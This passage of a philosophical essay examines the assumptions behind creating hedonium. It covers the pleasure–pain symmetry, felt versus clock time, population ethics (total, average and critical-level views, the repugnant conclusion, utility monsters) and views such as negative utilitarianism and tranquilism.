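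Shulman suggests that people's choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved support the symmetry. Knutsson replies that we can't count the neurons needed for equal quantities of pleasure and pain until we know what makes the quantities equal. He also asks how the choices of existing humans and animals could tell us about future hardware. If people wouldn't accept a minute of their worst pain for a minute of their greatest pleasure, Shulman can say that evolution has skewed their experience, but then he can't also use such choices as evidence that H = D.

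Knutsson points out that even if H and D were equal, dolorium might be cheaper or easier to develop than hedonium, because H and D leave out the cost of creating the hardware and software. Equality also would not show that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, because H and D measure totals per joule, and a large total can come from many faint feelings.

A maximiser needs only some of these comparisons to choose a design for hedonium. If every design contains only pleasure, it can choose the most efficient one without comparing pleasure with pain. But it must still judge whether one intense pleasure is worth more than a thousand faint ones in minds of a different kind. Once it has chosen a design, comparing the minds is easy, because exact copies all feel the same pleasure.

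### Whether pleasure and pain lie on one scale

Some philosophers doubt that pleasures have enough in common to be measured. Drinking a cold beer, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy don't seem to share a sensation. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (Moen 2012) calls this the heterogeneity objection and considers three replies.

One view is that pleasures are the experiences we want to have. Moen thinks this gets things backwards, because we want pancakes for their pleasant taste. Another view, which he attributes to Bentham, is that each experience comes with a separate feeling of pleasure or pain, like a reading on an inner meter. Moen objects that when you jam your finger, you feel the pain in the finger itself, not a neutral sensation there followed by a drop on a meter. And if you eat chocolate while pinching yourself, you can feel pleasure and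 pain at once, which a single meter couldn't record.

Moen's own view, dimensionalism, is that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of a dimension along which experiences vary. Eating bread, for example, may be pleasant for four slices, neutral for two more and painful after the seventh. Moen borrows an analogy from Shelly Kagan, who compared pleasantness to the volume of a sound. A symphony and falling rain have little in common, but one can still be louder than the other.

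This is a good answer to the claim that pleasures are too different to compare. But a dimension of more and less only lets us rank pleasures. It doesn't tell us whether one pleasure is twice as great as another, or whether ten units above neutral is as far from neutral as ten units below. For sound, we can measure air pressure, but nobody knows of anything similar for pleasure. Moen's scale could therefore exist without supporting the arithmetic that H and D require.

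Dimensionalism would also rule out the purest versions of hedonium, which would contain pleasure and no other experience. The view compares pleasure to volume, which can't exist without a sound. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Moen cites as an earlier supporter of the view, held that pleasure can't exist without some pleasant experience. Supplying that experience may take few extra resources, since a feeling of warmth might be enough.

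Magnus Vinding doubts that pleasure extends as far above neutral as suffering extends below it. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, he describes the Epicurean view that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On a related view of motivation, we act to relieve cravings and needs, so no state is better than one in which none of them bothers us. He cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss but denies that pleasure exists as a positive quality. Vinding also considers the suggestion that we would think better of pleasure if we had felt its extremes. He replies that we are far from the worst suffering too, so our limited experience is no reason to favour symmetry.

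If the Epicureans are right, H is zero, and a universe of hedonium would be no better in this respect than an empty one. It is hard to believe this about someone laughing with a friend, who seems to feel something better than an absence of trouble. But Thisdell has presumably felt more bliss than most people who say so, and introspection gives us no obvious way to decide between them. (Whether pleasure could make up for suffering, even if the two were equally intense, is a separate question.)

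### How much better the best experiences are

Gómez-Emilsson tried to find out how widely pleasures and pains vary in intensity by asking people to compare the most extreme ones they could remember. In 2019 he collected 110 responses through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots. The remaining 97 people described their most pleasant and most painful experiences and estimated how many times more intense each was than the second most intense.

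He and Chris Percy analysed the same survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). After they excluded unclear answers, 77 people remained for each comparison. The median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the second most intense, for both pleasure and pain. Most people had also rated their experiences from 0 to 10, and these ratings implied much smaller gaps. Someone might rate two pleasures 10 and 9, which implies that the first was about 1.1 times as intense, yet say that it was twice as intense. For 88 per cent of the pleasures and 86 per cent of the pains, the stated ratio was larger than the one implied by the ratings.

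Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that people squeeze a wide range of feeling into the top of the scale, and that the most intense experiences are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Six or seven doublings would be enough to produce that range. But the survey didn't ask about mild experiences, and the gap between someone's two most extreme memories could be much larger than the gaps between milder experiences.

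The answers may not even be about intensity. Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that he didn't say whether he meant the best minute of someone's life or the best month. The pleasures people mentioned most often were falling in love and having children, and the most common pain was a father's death. Someone who calls the birth of a daughter twice as good as a holiday may mean that it mattered twice as much. The sample is also small, and people may use "twice as good" loosely. (The 2023 article describes the respondents as highly educated because they had a "master's qualification". According to Gómez-Emilsson's original account, "Masters" is a status for workers with a good record on the website, and he required it for only 90 of the 110 responses.)

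Even a perfect survey of this kind would provide little information about hedonium, because it wouldn't measure how much energy an intense pleasure takes compared with a faint one.

### Clock time and felt time

The amount of pleasure in an experience also depends on how long it lasts. A computer might run a mind a thousand times faster than a brain does, so that one second felt like a quarter of an hour. Mogensen (2025) argues that there is little reason to believe, as many people do, that the amount of pleasure depends on felt time rather than clock time.

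His summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, considers what felt duration might be. One theory is that an event seems longer when more conscious thoughts occur during it. Mogensen finds this plausible, but he doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because someone's thoughts move faster. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might make a pain worse by leaving less of each second free of it, but then the pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

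Jason Schukraft, who studied how time may feel to different animals, compares duration with intensity. An electric shock matters because of how bad it feels, whatever its voltage, so perhaps what matters about duration is also how long it feels. Mogensen replies that the analogy instead supports timing the sensation rather than its physical cause. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning sensation lasted rather than how long your hand was on the stove, and a clock can measure how long the sensation lasted.

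The usual argument for felt time is that speeding up a simulation makes no difference to the people inside, who couldn't notice the change. Mogensen answers that two experiences can be indistinguishable at every moment and still differ in value. A steady pain that lasts two seconds is surely worse than an otherwise identical pain that lasts one, even though each instant of the shorter pain corresponds to an instant of the longer one that feels just the same.

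This reply is convincing if the pain is continuous, but a computer works in steps. One commenter on Mogensen's summary points out that slowing a processor's clock lengthens the pauses between steps without changing the speed of the signals. If the mind feels nothing during the pauses, slowing it down adds no pleasure or pain.

How fast to run hedonium machines could depend on whether pleasure is measured in clock time or felt time. Suppose a blissful program takes a million steps. If felt time matters, and depends only on the steps, the program contains the same amount of pleasure at any speed. If clock time matters and the bliss continues through the pauses, running the program ten times more slowly yields ten times the pleasure from the same computation. The best design might then be a mind that computes very little and spends a thousand years on one pleasant moment. Shulman defined H as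 hedons "per joule" or "per computation", but designers would have to know which to maximise, because a very slow machine could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Telling pleasure from its signs

An optimiser needs a test for pleasure, and it will look for whatever passes the test with the fewest resources. A recording will pass a test that checks for a voice saying it feels wonderful, and a counter will pass one that checks for a high number in a variable called "reward". The optimiser needn't be confused or dishonest to produce these, since both meet the test's criteria.

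Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that copying the description of a happy mind may fail to copy the happiness. He asks what makes the symbols in a mind mean anything. Napoleon's thoughts at Waterloo were about real soldiers and a real battle. If a brain formed by chance out of a black hole's radiation and went through the same thoughts for a day, it would think it was commanding an army, but its thoughts wouldn't correspond to anything around it. Armstrong worries that a happy state copied across the universe might similarly fail to correspond to anything.

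Suppose part of a mind's happiness is the thought that it could explore the country around it. In a universe packed with copies of that mind, there is no country to explore, even a virtual one. If the program never tries to go anywhere, we could change "could explore" to "couldn't explore" throughout the code and it would run the same way. Armstrong concludes that a happy mind needs an environment rich enough to give its thoughts meaning, so hedonium might have to be much more complicated than its advocates expect.

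This argument is strong for happiness that consists in believing something, such as pride in an achievement or delight at a proposal, but weaker for simple pleasures. A warm bath feels pleasant whether or not the bather is thinking about anything, and an animal with a much simpler mind than ours may enjoy the warmth as much as we do. The brain that formed by chance also raises a difficulty for Armstrong. If it went through Napoleon's toothache as well as his thoughts about the battle, it is hard to believe that the lack of a tooth would stop the pain.

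Armstrong's argument shows that calling a state "happiness" in a program doesn't make it happiness. We can check a test for pleasure in people by comparing what they say with what they do and what happens in their brains. Engineers might try to extend this to hedonium by starting with a simulated person who can talk, removing one faculty at a time, and asking after each change whether she still feels as good. At some point they would have to remove her ability to understand the question, and from then on they could rely only on their theory of consciousness to judge whether she felt anything.

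## How to add up welfare across many beings

Even if engineers solved these problems and could measure exactly how well off every mind was, they would still have to decide how to combine the measurements. With the same resources they might make a few ecstatic minds, many contented ones, or none, and they couldn't work out which outcome is best just from knowing how each mind would feel. The fourth of the seven commitments, that the welfare of new beings adds up, is one answer, but philosophers have proposed several others.

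### Total, average and critical-level views

In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes the main theories with simple formulas. Let n be the number of beings who ever exist in an outcome and a be their average lifetime welfare.

| View | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total view | n × a |
| Average view | a |
| Critical-level view | n × (a − c), where c is a fixed positive level |

On the total view, adding a being with welfare 5 adds 5 to the value of the outcome. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 2, adding the same being adds 3, and adding a being with welfare 1 makes the outcome worse by 1, even though that being is glad to be alive. On the average view, the effect depends on everyone else's welfare, so adding a being with welfare 5 improves a world whose average is 4 and worsens one whose average is 6.

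If two outcomes contain the same number of beings, all three formulas rank them the same way. The choice of formula therefore usually doesn't matter to a charity that helps existing people, but it does matter to someone deciding how many minds to create with a galaxy's resources.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. These views have no single formula. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." As Greaves states the idea, adding someone without changing anyone else's welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

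Neutrality, the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose we could create Ann with welfare 1 or with welfare 5. If each option were exactly as good as not creating her, the two would be equally good, but surely 5 is better. A defender of neutrality can reply that creating Ann and not creating her can't be compared in value, but then a great many outcomes can't be ranked against each other.

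### Counting all minds equally

The case for filling the universe also requires welfare to count equally whenever, wherever and in whatever kind of mind it occurs. Nearly all the beings in question would live far away and in the distant future, and many might run on computers.

Suppose someone counts welfare 1 per cent less for each year that passes before it occurs. Over 10,000 years this divides its value by more than 10⁴³, so a population of 10³⁸ people living that far in the future would together count for less than one person today. Bostrom allows that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be minute, because crossing the Virgo Supercluster would take over a hundred million years even at the speed of light. It is hard to see why welfare should matter less merely because it is later. A toothache in the year 2500 will hurt as much as one today. (We may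 be less sure that anyone will be alive to have it, but that is a matter of probability.)

Distance in space seems even less important in itself. People help their own communities more than they help strangers, but this may only reflect a belief that they owe their communities more. A happy life in another galaxy could still add as much good to the universe as a happy life in this one.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. This principle would cover a simulated person who functions and feels as we do, but not hedonium, whose functions and experiences would be very unlike ours. An advocate of hedonium needs the stronger claim that a given amount of pleasure counts the same in any mind that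 feels it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees, because he thinks a being's interests carry more weight if it has more sophisticated psychological capacities. If each of hedonium's simple minds had a thousandth of a human's status, that would cancel a thousandfold advantage in how efficiently hedonium produces pleasure.

### How to use 1,200 units

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of formula. A civilisation has 1,200 units of resources, and a mind given r units has welfare √r − 1. One unit brings a mind to zero, 4 units give it welfare 1, and 16 units give it welfare 3. Extra resources always help, but by less and less, so for any given number of minds the largest total comes from equal shares. If there are n minds, each gets 1,200/n units, and their total welfare is

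n × (√(1,200/n) − 1) = √(1,200n) − n.

Adding minds increases both the first term and the amount subtracted. The total is largest when the two increase at the same rate, which is when √1,200 / (2√n) = 1, or n = 300. Each mind then has 4 units and welfare 1, and the total is 300.

With a critical level of 1, we subtract a further 1 for every mind, so the quantity to maximise is √(1,200n) − 2n. This is largest when √1,200 / (2√n) = 2, which gives n = 75. Each mind then has 16 units and a welfare of 3, which is 2 above the critical level, so the outcome has a total value of 150. The outcome with 300 minds, which was best on the total view, now has a value of 0 because each mind's welfare is exactly at the critical level.

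On the average view, the best plan is to give everything to one mind, because a mind's welfare rises with its share. That mind's welfare will be √1,200 − 1, or about 33.6.

| Number of minds | Welfare of each | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 1 | Value on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| 12 | 9 | 108 | 96 | 9 |
| 75 | 3 | 225 | 150 | 3 |
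| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −1,200 | 0 |

On a person-affecting view, none of these rows is better than any other if nobody exists yet. If one person already exists, she should get all 1,200 units, as on the average view, but here because sharing them would make her worse off.

The best plans on the total and average views don't become more similar as a civilisation gets richer. With 2,400 units, the best plan on the total view is 600 minds with welfare 1, and any extra resources would go to creating more minds with welfare 1. On the average view, the civilisation would spend everything on making its one mind happier.

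However, the average view recommends a single mind only if nobody else has ever lived. The average covers everyone in history, and around a hundred billion people have already been born. If their average welfare was 1, creating the largest total surplus above 1 raises the average most, which again means about 75 minds with welfare 3. If their average was 0, creating about 300 minds with welfare 1 raises it most.

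The results also depend on how resources turn into welfare. If a mind's welfare were r − 1, with no diminishing returns, a single mind would be best on the total view too, because each extra mind would use up a unit just to reach zero. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, it also matters whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind. But even an engineer who knew these resource requirements perfectly would need to know which population theory to use before she could build the best possible universe.

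### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit raised the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons*. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, if ten billion people each have welfare 100, their total welfare is a trillion. If a life barely worth living has welfare 0.01, the total view ranks any population of more than 100 trillion such lives as better.

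As *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out, the problem of adding up welfare across many beings arises for any theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for utilitarianism.

A critical-level view avoids the original conclusion if the critical level is above 0.01, but enough lives just above the critical level will still be better than any number of wonderful ones. That is easy to accept if the critical level is high. But if it is 10, adding 1,000 people with welfare 9 lowers the value of the outcome by 1,000, while adding 10 people with welfare −50 lowers it by only 600, so it would be better to create ten people in torment than a thousand who enjoy their lives. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and the average view also implies it. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, adds that if everyone alive were in agony, creating one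 more person in very slightly milder agony would raise the average.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other features may turn out to be decisive. They did not jointly endorse the conclusion or the total view.

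They had different reasons for signing. Some think our intuitions mislead us because we can't picture a hundred trillion people and are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. They think we may also imagine ourselves as members of each population and prefer the happy one for selfish reasons, or take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life. Others doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough for the conclusion to have a definite meaning.

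One commenter on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), an online announcement of the statement, complains that the statement contains little argument and relies on its authors' standing. Another replies that most work in the field had assumed that a good theory must avoid the conclusion. The complaint is fair if the statement is supposed to show that the repugnant conclusion is acceptable. But people who dismiss the total view because "everyone" finds its implications absurd also rely on agreement, and the statement shows that there is less of it than they thought.

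Some of the signatories also suggest that the repugnant conclusion may never affect a real decision, since no actual choice involves unlimited numbers of people. This is reassuring about policy on Earth, but less so for a civilisation that could fill a supercluster. Bostrom estimates that a supercluster could support 10²³ biological people or 10³⁸ simulated ones. On the total view, the simulated population would be better even if each member had only a hundred-trillionth of a biological person's welfare.

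### Why no theory avoids every problem

Parfit also showed that a few small steps lead to the repugnant conclusion without relying on totals. An example begins with 100 people, each at welfare 10.

1. Add 100 people at welfare 2, without affecting anyone else. It is hard to see how this could make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive and harm nobody.
2. Change this to 200 people at welfare 7. This seems better, since there are just as many people, they are now equal, and they are better off on average.

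It seems to follow that a population of 200 people at welfare 7 is better than one of 100 people at welfare 10. We can then add 200 people at welfare 1 and change everyone's welfare to 4.5. If we keep repeating these steps, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

People who hold average and critical-level views can reject the first step. Theodore Sider described a theory on which the second step fails. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full and gives each person after that a smaller weight, which could be half the one before. With those weights, if Jim has welfare 100 and Bob has 20, their world is worth 100 + 10 = 110. If both had 65, it would be worth only 97.5, even though they would be equal and have more welfare in total. Greaves notes that Sider didn't believe this theory. He only wanted to show that someone could accept the first step and still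 avoid the repugnant conclusion.

Rachels thinks that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. He compares five minutes of the most intense pleasure with a day of pleasure so mild that it is barely better than being unconscious. We can get from the first to the second in eight steps, each roughly doubling the time and moderately reducing the intensity. He thinks that each step is an improvement but that the day is no better than the five minutes. If he is right, there might be no best way to use a galaxy, because every plan could have another that improved on it, which would be awkward for anyone who aims to bring about the best outcome.

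The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved more general results of this kind. Each proof starts with a list of conditions that seem obviously true, such as that adding happy people doesn't make things worse, and shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy them all. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) infers that our considered moral beliefs appear to be inconsistent, so at least one must be false. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius, 2009) states that the earlier results all included a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion. Someone who accepts that conclusion can therefore keep all the other conditions, and some signatories of the joint statement treat the theorems as arguments for accepting it.

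This helps the total view, because one implausible implication isn't enough to reject it if every rival has some too. But it doesn't show that the total view's implications are the least implausible. Some people find it easier to believe that adding happy people can make things worse than to believe the repugnant conclusion, and the proofs don't show that they are wrong.

### Utility monsters

Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", an extreme version of Sen's pleasure-wizard. These beings gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so to maximise total welfare, he said, we would all have to let such a monster devour us.

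Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, distinguishes monsters by how their welfare responds to resources. Suppose an ordinary person, whose welfare is √r − 1 when she has r units of resources, shares 1,200 units with a monster. If the monster's welfare is 10√r − 1, total welfare is highest when it gets about 1,188 units and the person gets 12, which leaves her with a welfare of about 2.4. If the monster's welfare is r − 1, each extra unit benefits it as much as the last, and total welfare is highest when the monster gets everything and the ordinary person doesn't exist. Barta thinks some inequality is acceptable, since a dying patient should get more of a doctor's attention than someone with a minor injury, but the second case is much harder to accept.

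Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as any life we know, which we can't imagine even dimly. Barta answers that the monster only has to be possible, and that people might one day build one. Parfit himself thought that a very large population could have the same effect as one extremely good life, because we can easily understand the idea of a million times as many people.

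Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become utility monsters in several ways. They prefer the name "super-beneficiaries" for beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. Software is quick to copy and may be cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

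Super-beneficiaries are also possible under other theories of welfare. On the preference-satisfaction view, minds designed to have easily satisfied desires would be super-beneficiaries. On an objective list view, digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than any human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual but include fast reproduction among the ways to make one. This conflates one being who outweighs humans with a crowd of beings who do so collectively. The difference matters because starving a billion people to delight one super-beneficiary seems outrageous, but asking one comfortable person to give something up for a billion needy ones does not. Hedonium could be one vast mind or a vast crowd of small ones, and people may find the crowd easier to accept.

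Super-beneficiaries are also a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone, human or digital, the same basic income. If the digital minds multiply fast enough, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tries to give everyone equal benefits, most of the money goes to digital minds, since a sum that would keep a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

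Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans would still be extremely rich, since 0.01 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think reachable is 2 million galaxies. Keeping to the compromise is harder, because once the super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian will think they should have the last 0.01 per cent as well.

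It would be safer for humans never to create them. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who makes a similar argument against creating "posthumans" whose claims would override ours. But if creating happy beings is good, this safety would mean giving up an enormous amount of good.

### Whether it is good to create a happy being

Rachels thinks that creating happy people is good. One objection is that this would give us a duty to have children. He replies that something can be good without being a duty, such as buying Girl Scout cookies, and that the money it takes to raise a child could save the lives of many existing children. He accepts that a God without such expenses would have to create infinitely many happy people. A civilisation with a spare galaxy is closer to God's position than to that of a couple considering another child, so it can't use the expense as a reason not to create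 happy people.

Another argument is that not creating a happy person is bad for nobody, so there can be no reason against it. Rachels answers with a case of Parfit's. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources, and this also changes who is born. People in later centuries have lives worth living, but if we had conserved more, different people would have existed instead and had better lives. Our policy is bad for none of the people who do exist, yet there is surely a reason against it. This refutes the general principle that an act can be objectionable only if it is bad for someone. But one could still hold that if people are going to exist, it is better for them to be happier people, without holding that it is better for there to be more of them.

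Creating a happy person also satisfies no wish she had beforehand. But Rachels points out that creating a miserable person, which everyone agrees is bad, frustrates no earlier wish either.

Many people think it is bad to create a miserable being but not good to create a happy one. Rachels tests this asymmetry by imagining an act that would create 100,000 blissful people but carry a slight risk of creating one more person whose life would fall just short of being worth living. If the happiness of new people counts for nothing, the act is wrong, which is hard to believe. According to Shulman and Bostrom, however, some defenders of the asymmetry think that happy lives can offset miserable ones even though there is no reason to create happy lives for their own sake. Someone with this view could approve of Rachels's act. She might want enough hedonium for happiness to outweigh suffering in the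 future, but she would see no reason to make more.

Rachels also argues more directly that if we have a reason not to create someone because her experiences would be unpleasant, we should also have a reason to create someone whose experiences would be pleasant, since both kinds of experience matter because of how they feel. A critic can deny the parallel on the grounds that a miserable person has to endure her misery, whereas nobody misses out on happiness if a happy person is never created.

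Rachels offers the critic two other cases. He thinks it would be good if God added ten billion flourishing people to a distant part of the cosmos. He also thinks it would be wrong for everyone to take a drug that made them infertile and perfectly content about it, so that theirs was the last generation. He counts these intuitions as only slight evidence. The drug case is particularly hard to interpret, because our reaction may come from thinking of how lonely the last few people would be.

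He also takes an argument from Parfit that compares whole lives with parts of lives. If you die tomorrow, the world loses your remaining happy years. If those years would have been better than nothing, it seems a whole happy life can be better than nothing too. The critic will say that your remaining years matter because you are here to want them.

Rachels also claims that the happiness of possible people matters just as much as the happiness of existing adults. Suppose Cayce's life has neutral value. Rachels thinks it would be equally good to make Cayce very happy or to create a new person who was just as happy. Few people would agree, but the case for a universe of happy beings doesn't depend on so strong a claim. If each new person's happiness counted for only a millionth as much as Cayce's, the happiness of 10³⁸ new people would still count for vastly more than that of everyone alive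 today. To resist this conclusion, one has to give possible people's happiness no weight at all as a reason to create them, or deny that its value keeps adding up as the number of people grows.

Giving it no weight also causes problems. Most large policies change who is born, so on a strict person-affecting view we would have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people in later centuries. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* discusses a formal rule that makes it wrong to add people if adding no one is the uniquely best outcome for those who will exist anyway. The rule can forbid creating new people, however happy they would be, if they would take even a little from existing people.

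### What existing people could gain from the cosmos

According to Bostrom, a person-affecting utilitarian would count human extinction as a harm to people who already exist, not as the loss of everyone who might have lived. If nobody alive today will survive long enough to use the resources of other stars, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he was writing. He considers this a very large disaster but one comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among others.

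The answer changes if some of today's people might live to benefit from settling space. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, given how unreliable technological forecasts have been. If success would give a person a billion years of happy life, a 1 per cent chance of it is worth ten million years in expectation, far more than the 40 years.

This calculation assumes that people can keep benefiting from more life and more resources. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. If welfare grew as √r − 1, where r is a person's resources, a million times the resources would make someone only about a thousand times as well off. But Bostrom suggests that advanced technology might let people use resources to live longer and expand their minds, and that these benefits might not diminish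 so quickly.

A person-affecting utilitarian, who sees no value in creating happy people for its own sake, has a reason to hurry that a total utilitarian lacks. She wants people alive today to live to see humanity settle the stars, so she would have to weigh the risk that faster technological development kills everyone against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait. The total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. The person-affecting utilitarian would also have no reason to fill more galaxies with happy minds if those galaxies could do nothing more for anyone who already existed.

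## How much happiness can make up for suffering

Even a universe designed for happiness would probably contain some suffering, if only through mistakes or the actions of rivals. The case for filling the universe with happiness therefore depends on the fifth of the seven commitments, that happiness can outweigh suffering.

Most people accept that happiness can make up for suffering within their own lives, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Hedonium is different because its minds would feel only pleasure, and any suffering would fall on beings who got none of that pleasure. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially not someone else's pain.

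### Equal weight, extra weight and thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes several views about how suffering compares with happiness. A simple formula covers some of them:

value = happiness − k × suffering.

Classical utilitarians think one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. Someone who gives suffering extra weight thinks it takes more happiness, such as 10 units. On a threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, though happiness can outweigh milder suffering. Strict negative utilitarians think no amount of happiness can outweigh even a pinprick. They may let happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, or give it no weight at all.

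Suppose that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient (whether pain takes fewer resources to produce is a separate dispute). If 99 per cent of a civilisation's resources go into hedonium and 1 per cent into dolorium, every 100 units of resources yield 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The value is 99 − k, where k is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering, so the future is good overall only if k is below 99. If only one part in a million of the resources becomes dolorium, the future is good as long as k is below 999,999.

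If the civilisation used all 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think reachable, one part in a million would be 20,000 galaxies of dolorium. Someone with a threshold view would prefer this to a future with 1 per cent dolorium, but would think both worse than an empty universe if the suffering were severe enough. The severity depends on how the dolorium is designed. The most efficient design might produce a vast number of mild headaches. No number of mild headaches would cross a threshold based on how badly any one being suffers.

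### What extra weight means

Ord doubts that k means anything, because happiness and suffering share no natural unit. If we measure both by how much they matter morally, a unit of each matters equally, so k is 1 by definition. Benthamite, a writer on the EA Forum, suggests defining a unit of happiness as the most that a brain made from a certain number of particles could feel, and a unit of suffering as the most that a brain made from the same number of particles could suffer.

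The example with 99 per cent hedonium does something similar with energy. This gives k a meaning but mixes a question of fact with one of value. A classical utilitarian who thought the suffering brain felt 50 times as bad as the happy brain felt good could set k at 50 without giving suffering any extra moral weight.

Ord thinks the other option is to measure happiness and suffering by how much they contribute to the welfare of the person who feels them. Suppose everyone can gain 10 units of happiness by accepting 5 units of suffering. Everyone would be better off, but someone who sets k at 3 must call the change bad, because its value is 10 − 5k, which is negative if k is more than 2.

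This is a serious objection to giving suffering extra weight within a life. It doesn't affect the view that each person's happiness can make up for her own suffering and that only lives that are bad overall get extra weight. On that view, a change that improves everyone's life always makes the outcome better. The beings who suffered for the sake of hedonium might well have lives that are bad overall.

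### Suffering for the sake of others

Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that suffering is urgent in a way that a lack of happiness isn't. In his view, leaving a planet empty when we could have filled it with bliss is at most a victimless crime, and it overrides nobody's wishes. He also objects to Shulman's suggestion that great pains and much more intense pleasures could be satisfying on balance. He replies that some beings suffer so badly that they declare nothing could compensate for it, so the balance can't satisfy them.

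A critic could reply that someone in ecstasy may be just as sure that it is worth any amount of suffering, and that we have no reason to trust only the judgement of the person in agony. Vinding's point is strongest when different beings have the pleasure and the pain, because the one in ecstasy is then judging suffering that someone else endures. It is much weaker when one person has both and later thinks the pleasure was worth the pain.

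Giving happiness and suffering equal weight also implies that torturing some beings for the pleasure of others could in theory be right. Vinding complains that defenders of equal weight usually answer that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. He thinks we face a realistic version whenever we must choose between preventing extreme suffering and creating new happy beings.

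The best-known case of this type is Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Some citizens leave when they learn of it. Many readers sympathise with them, but this may not support a threshold view. Mogensen (2022) argues in *The weight of suffering* that readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, whom the city uses for its own benefit. Walking away does nothing for her, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to bring about a better outcome.

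Mogensen then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that her misery contributes nothing to the city's happiness, but the citizens would have to give up that happiness to help her. He no longer finds it obvious that they should help her. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that this sort of change doesn't alter his own intuition, so the case doesn't settle the matter.

### Tranquilism

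A more radical reason to deny that happiness can make up for suffering is that happiness may have no positive value. Gloor (2017) proposes in *Tranquilism* that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. Unlike a preference, which someone can have while asleep, a craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different. On this view, no experience has positive value. Bliss, absorption in a task and calm contentment are all as good as an experience can be, and an experience gets worse as the craving in it gets stronger.

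Gloor imagines someone lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. This person learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available nearby, but they would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, and they would not remember it afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine for them to stay in bed. Similarly, someone absorbed in a meal of potatoes may want nothing else, even if pizza would have given her more pleasure. She would notice a lack only if she compared the two meals.

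Most people would probably agree that staying in bed isn't a mistake, but we can pass up something good without making a mistake, as when we skip an excellent film because it's showing across town. Gloor also cites people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but aren't bothered by it. Their experience may show that craving is what makes pain bad, but not that no state is better than one without craving.

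The view is hardest to accept about the best moments of a life, such as holding a newborn child. Gloor replies that much of the appeal of these moments comes from what they mean in someone's life, and that they would be much less appealing if they rested on false memories. If he is right, this weakens the case for creating hedonium more than the case for creating happy lives, because hedonium might consist of intense pleasures that aren't part of anyone's life.

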